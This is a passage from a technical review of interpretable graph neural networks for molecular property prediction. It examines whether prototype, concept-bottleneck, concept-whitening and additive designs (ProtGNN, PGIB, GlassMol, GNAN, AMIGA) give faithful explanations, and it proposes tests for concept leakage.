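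## Are prototype, concept and additive designs harder to bypass?

An extractor and a classifier can develop a code because the classifier is a neural network, which can learn to link any set of atoms to any prediction. Prototype, concept and additive designs replace the classifier with a short formula with readable inputs, such as similarities to known examples, chemical properties or contributions from single atoms. The formula gives the output exactly, but its inputs often come from a neural network that has processed the whole molecule, so they may not mean what their labels suggest.

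### Prototypes

ProtGNN's encoder, an ordinary graph network, turns the whole molecule into one vector. Zhang and colleagues define the molecule's similarity to a prototype as

log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small number such as 0.0001. The similarity is 9.2 when the vectors coincide and 0.7 when d is 1. A final layer weights the similarities to all prototypes and converts the totals into class probabilities. Nothing else about the molecule reaches that layer, so the similarities and weights are faithful by construction.

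A prototype starts as a vector, a list of numbers that chemists cannot interpret. So every few passes through the training data, ProtGNN replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest fragment from a training molecule of the same class. It finds this fragment with a tree search that trims atoms from the edges of molecules. A drawing of the fragment shows what the prototype stands for, but not which atoms of a new molecule resemble it.

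Suppose the encoder counts nitro groups and benzene rings, and one prototype comes from nitrobenzene, with the vector (1, 1). Nitromethane has the vector (1, 0) and benzene has (0, 1). Both are at distance 1 from the prototype, so both have a similarity of 0.7, nitromethane because of its nitro group and benzene because of its ring. The similarity is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show which atoms produced it. Christiansen and colleagues suspected that translating the similarity into atoms made the highlighted subgraphs unfaithful. PIGNN narrows the search by matching the vectors of single atoms, but those vectors also reflect the atoms' surroundings.

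An extended version, ProtGNN+, tries to find the part of the molecule that matches each prototype. For each prototype, a small network scores the molecule's bonds, and the encoder then runs again on the selected fragment. The final formula uses the fragment's similarity to the prototype. This is an improvement because the second run starts from the fragment's raw features, and bonds with a score of 0 can't affect it. But the scores are soft and depend on vectors from the first run, so information from the rest of the molecule can still leak in through bonds with low scores or through the choice of fragment. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which switching to fragments preserves a correct prediction, but their theorem assumes that each fragment's vector stays close to the whole molecule's. For the correct class, the distance between these two vectors must be less than about 41% of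 the molecule's distance from the prototype.

In *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, Seo, Kim and Park criticize ProtGNN for comparing whole molecules. In their example of a mutagenic molecule, ProtGNN's prototype contains many rings but leaves out the nitro group. Their network, PGIB, first runs the encoder over the whole molecule, then gives each atom a probability of keeping its vector. It replaces the vectors that aren't kept with random noise that has the same average and spread as the atoms' vectors. PGIB then pools the result and compares it with the prototypes.

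In the paper's example, PGIB selects the nitro group, but it adds noise only after message passing. By then, the nitrogen's vector can already contain information about the ring, and adding noise to the ring atoms' vectors doesn't remove it. ProtGNN+ is stricter in this respect because it re-encodes the fragment from scratch.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck network first estimates a set of named properties and then predicts from those estimates alone. *GlassMol* (Rivera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds one for molecules. RDKit, a chemistry program, computes about 200 properties of each training molecule, and a language model picks the 40 that seem most relevant to the task. An encoder learns to estimate these 40, and a linear layer computes a weighted sum of the estimates. Training minimises the prediction loss plus the average error of the estimates.

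The sum is exact, and a chemist can see how much each property added. But the linear layer receives the network's estimates, which can differ slightly from the real values. Suppose every molecule in a dataset has exactly one ring, and the network estimates 1.03 rings for molecules with a nitro group and 0.97 for the others. If the linear layer computes 200 × estimated rings − 200, it outputs 6 or −6, which gives a probability of "mutagenic" of 99.8% or 0.2%. This is an example of concept leakage, because the explanation attributes the prediction to the number of rings even though every molecule has the same number. With 40 concepts, an error of 0.03 in one of them adds less than 0.001 to the training loss.

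Three tests can expose such a bypass:

- Fix the concepts. The tester replaces each estimate with the real value. In the example, every molecule then gets a ring count of 1 and a probability of 50%, so the predictions collapse.
- Shuffle them. The tester exchanges estimates between molecules whose real values are the same. This should change nothing, but here a nitro compound can receive 0.97 and get the wrong label. Shuffling among all molecules is a cruder test, which shows whether the prediction uses the concept at all.
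- Cut the other channel. If the network also passes on information without a name, the tester sets that information to its average and measures how well the concepts predict alone. The reverse test holds the concepts at their averages and leaves the rest intact.

Correcting the estimated concept values is unusually easy for molecules, because RDKit can compute the real values for any new compound. A linear model of the 40 computed properties is also a natural baseline. GlassMol would be such a model if its estimates were perfect, so any accuracy beyond the best linear model must come from errors in the estimates.

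Rivera and colleagues report none of these tests, and their other results are ambiguous. On 13 sets of drug molecules, the concept layer raised the graph network's average score for ranking positive compounds above negative ones from 0.766 to 0.778. But on hERG, a test for drugs that block a channel in the heart, it lowered the score from 0.790 to 0.695. Concepts picked by the language model worked better than random ones, which suggests that the choice of concepts matters. But adding random errors to the concept labels during training hardly affected performance. They interpret this as robustness, and random errors may average out, but the result would be the same if the linear layer didn't need accurate concepts.

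They also found that a very high weight on the concept term hurts performance. This suggests that the linear layer needed more than the real property values, though the high weight may simply have made training harder.

To check the explanations, they compared the most important concepts in two molecules with the atoms highlighted by TopoPool, another neural network, and found good agreement. This comparison tests whether the explanations are plausible, but it uses a learned model's output as the standard.

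### Concept whitening and the unnamed axes

Concept whitening, a method from image recognition, assigns names to some of the numbers inside a network but doesn't require the prediction to pass through them. *Explainable AI in drug discovery* (Proietti, Ragno and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to molecules. A whitening step transforms the atoms' vectors so that their entries, or axes, have an average of zero, equal spread and no correlation with one another. A rotation then turns the axes so that molecules with a given property score high on that property's axis. For BBBP, the properties included having fewer than five nitrogen and oxygen atoms and a polar surface area above 70.73.

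Each layer of the networks had 128 axes, only five of which were named for concepts. All 128 continue to the next layer, and the design doesn't force the prediction to depend on the named five. Whitening removes correlations between axes, but it doesn't confine a concept's information to its own axis. For example, if one axis is equally likely to hold −1, 0 or 1 and another holds the square of that value, the two are uncorrelated even though the first determines the second.

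Accuracy doesn't show which axes a network's predictions depend on. Concept whitening raised the best BBBP network's ranking score from 0.89 to 0.97, and Proietti and colleagues credit the concepts with making the vectors more informative. On ClinTox, which compares approved drugs with drugs that failed for toxicity, they also tried eight concepts one at a time. Each concept, from molecular weight to the number of hydrogen-bond donors, raised the score from 0.86 to between 0.91 and 0.95. Because the gains are so similar, they may come from the whitening or the additional training rather than from the choice of concept. Aligning an axis with a random group of molecules would be a useful control.

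The method also doesn't show which atoms a concept depends on, so Proietti and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to the concept axes. This brings back the approximation that self-explaining networks were meant to avoid. For the axis that represents the number of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen), GNNExplainer mostly highlighted oxygen and nitrogen, so that axis seems to track its concept. Removing the atoms that GNNExplainer marked as important for the prediction lowered the predicted probability by 0.31 on BBBP, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary network. The standard deviations were about 0.4, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

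The study closest to a disruption test used crystals. In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) trained a network with concept whitening to recognise three ways in which layers of atoms stack, using three angles between atoms as the concepts. As they added more noise to the angles in the training data, accuracy fell only from about 85% to 72%, even though the network had largely stopped learning the concepts at the highest noise level. Always guessing the most common stacking type would be right at most 38% of the time.

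Joseph and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but it is a problem for interpretability, because a network that stays fairly accurate without its concepts must have another way to reach the answer. In their base design, separate output layers predict the stacking type and the concepts from the same vector, so the stacking prediction doesn't use the concept estimates. Because they retrained the network at each noise level, the experiment shows that a network can bypass the concepts, but not how much the original one did.

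Hard concepts leave less room for hidden information. *Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures* (Giannini, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) assigns each node to exactly one of a fixed number of types, counts the nodes of each type and applies a linear classifier to the counts. In the paper's example, a graph of five nodes with two neighbours each becomes (0, 0, 5), and a graph with two three-neighbour nodes and three two-neighbour nodes becomes (2, 0, 3). The counts are whole numbers, so they can't take a value like 1.03, which rules out the leak in the ring example.

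The network learns these types through message passing without naming them, though, so a person has to interpret each one from examples. In a molecule, one type might be "ring carbon", but with enough layers another could be "any atom in a molecule with a nitro group", which would hide the reason again. Giannini and colleagues tested the design on graphs of algebraic structures, so its behaviour on molecules is unknown.

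### One prediction, many sums

An additive design gives each atom a number and adds the numbers up. The sum always matches the output, but different contributions can have the same sum. Suppose one network gives nitrobenzene's nitrogen a contribution of 0.6 and the carbon bonded to it 0.2, each based only on the atom's own features. In a second network, one message-passing step moves five sixths of the nitrogen's number to that carbon:

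| | Nitrogen | Carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After one message | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.8 |

The first explanation points to the nitro group and the second to the ring. If every nitro group passes on the same share, the two networks compute the same function, so no experiment that edits molecules and compares predictions can show which explanation is better. More generally, if two atoms' vectors each contain the other's features, a network can subtract any function of both atoms from one contribution and add it to the other without changing the prediction. The same is possible in SEAL, which adds up contributions from fragments, wherever messages cross a fragment boundary.

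The graph neural additive network (GNAN) avoids mixing features inside a neural network. It learns a curve f for each feature and one curve ρ for distance. The number it assigns to atom i for feature k is

Σ ρ( 1/(1 + distance from i to j) ) × f( feature k of atom j ) / n

where the sum runs over all atoms j, including i, and n is the number of atoms at that distance from i. The output is the total over all atoms and features, with a final conversion to a probability if the task needs one. A chemist can plot every curve, and together they describe the whole computation. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), in *SUPERMAN*, which extends GNAN to medical records and news, write that it shows exactly how each node contributes.

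The sum is exact, but each atom's score includes contributions from the features of other atoms. *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two connected nodes. The features of the first are worth 1 and those of the second 0. If ρ is 1 within a node and 0.5 between neighbours, GNAN scores the nodes 1 and 0.5, although all the evidence comes from the first. Grouping the same terms by the node they come from gives scores of 1.5 and 0, with the same total.

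The curves have no fixed scale either. Doubling f and halving ρ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the height of a curve means little by itself. GNAN also represents structure only through distances, so it can't tell some graphs apart. In a triangular prism, each of the six nodes has three others at distance 1 and two at distance 2. The same is true of a six-node graph in which three nodes each connect to all three of the others, but only the prism contains triangles.

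### How AMIGA restricts the sum

In October 2026, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed AMIGA, which keeps each atom's contribution closer to the atom itself. Before training, it searches the training graphs for motifs, in this case patterns of three to five connected nodes that occur more often than in randomly rewired graphs. The patterns ignore the elements. AMIGA then describes each atom by its own features x and by counts c of how many copies of each motif include it. The atom's contribution is

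F(x) + S(c) + A(x) × B(c)

The three terms cover features, structure and their interaction. The model has no message passing, so the carbon's contribution can depend on its element and the shape of its surroundings but not on whether its neighbour is nitrogen. This blocks the transfer in the nitrobenzene example.

AMIGA also requires each term to average zero over the training data, with every graph counting equally. Without this rule, the network could add 1 to F and subtract 1 from S without changing any output. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that each atom-level function has only one split into terms that satisfies the rule.

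As they point out, the uniqueness applies only to the three terms as wholes, so different sets of curves for single features and motifs can still produce the same term. The theorem also takes the atom-level function as given. If every molecule in a dataset had equal numbers of nitrogen and bromine atoms, AMIGA could move 0.3 from each nitrogen to each bromine without changing any of its predictions on that dataset. A chemist could at least tell these two versions apart, since their predictions would differ for a molecule with only one of the elements.

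An atom's exact contribution is also different from the effect of removing it. In one molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset, AMIGA's contributions sum to −2.83, and a constant of 0.67 brings the score to −2.16. The score is for "non-mutagenic", so a negative value favours "mutagenic". Three bromine atoms contribute −0.87 each, but deleting one need not change the score by 0.87, because it would also change the motif counts of nearby atoms. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues state that the contributions do not estimate causal effects.

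They tested AMIGA's explanations against planted motifs on two synthetic datasets. Each graph contains one or more five-node houses. The network must predict the sum of the features inside the house in BA-Reg 1 and the number of houses in BA-Reg 2. The table gives AUROC for the explanations and the average prediction error of the network they explain:

| Explanation | Network explained | BA-Reg 1: AUROC | BA-Reg 1: error | BA-Reg 2: AUROC | BA-Reg 2: error |
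|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGA's contributions | AMIGA | 0.99 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GNAN's node scores | GNAN | 0.71 | 372.1 | 0.45 | 8.87 |
| GNNExplainer | GIN | 0.94 | 108.4 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | GIN | 0.88 | 108.4 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

AMIGA found the motifs almost perfectly, but the table doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful than the post-hoc ones. GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients explained a separately trained GIN, whose error on BA-Reg 1 was 26 times AMIGA's. As in the earlier comparison of GSAT with post-hoc explainers, the gap may come from the networks rather than the explanations. GNAN's low scores may also come from its network, which predicted both targets badly. The datasets also suit AMIGA, because the house motif has five nodes, the largest size AMIGA searches for.

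Another synthetic experiment tested AMIGA's contributions directly. The researchers generated 2,000 random graphs whose labels were sums of known feature, structure and interaction effects for each node, plus noise. They gave AMIGA the two relevant motifs and trained it on the graph labels alone. After they shifted the zero point of its curves to match the true formula, its three terms differed from the true effects by typical errors of 0.04 to 0.09, on effects that ranged up to about 3. AMIGA can therefore recover the right terms when the label is a sum of this form, but the experiment does not show whether molecular properties have that form.

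For molecules there is no comparable test of AMIGA's explanations, only of its predictions. The first two rows give ranking scores, and the others give average errors:

| Molecular task | GIN | GNAN | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| NCI1, anticancer activity (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Crippen, preference for oil over water (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
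| QM9, energy of the highest occupied orbital (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| QM9, polarizability (lower is better) | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.35 |

AMIGA is usually more accurate than GNAN but less accurate than GIN on all five tasks, so the restrictions that make its sums readable also reduce its accuracy. On Mutagenicity, a version of AMIGA with only the feature term, which is effectively one number per element, scored 0.75, about the same as GNAN. The full model's extra accuracy comes from the structure and interaction terms, whose motifs contain no elements. AMIGA can learn that bromine matters more in some shapes than in others, but it has no motif for a nitro group, only for three atoms attached to a fourth.
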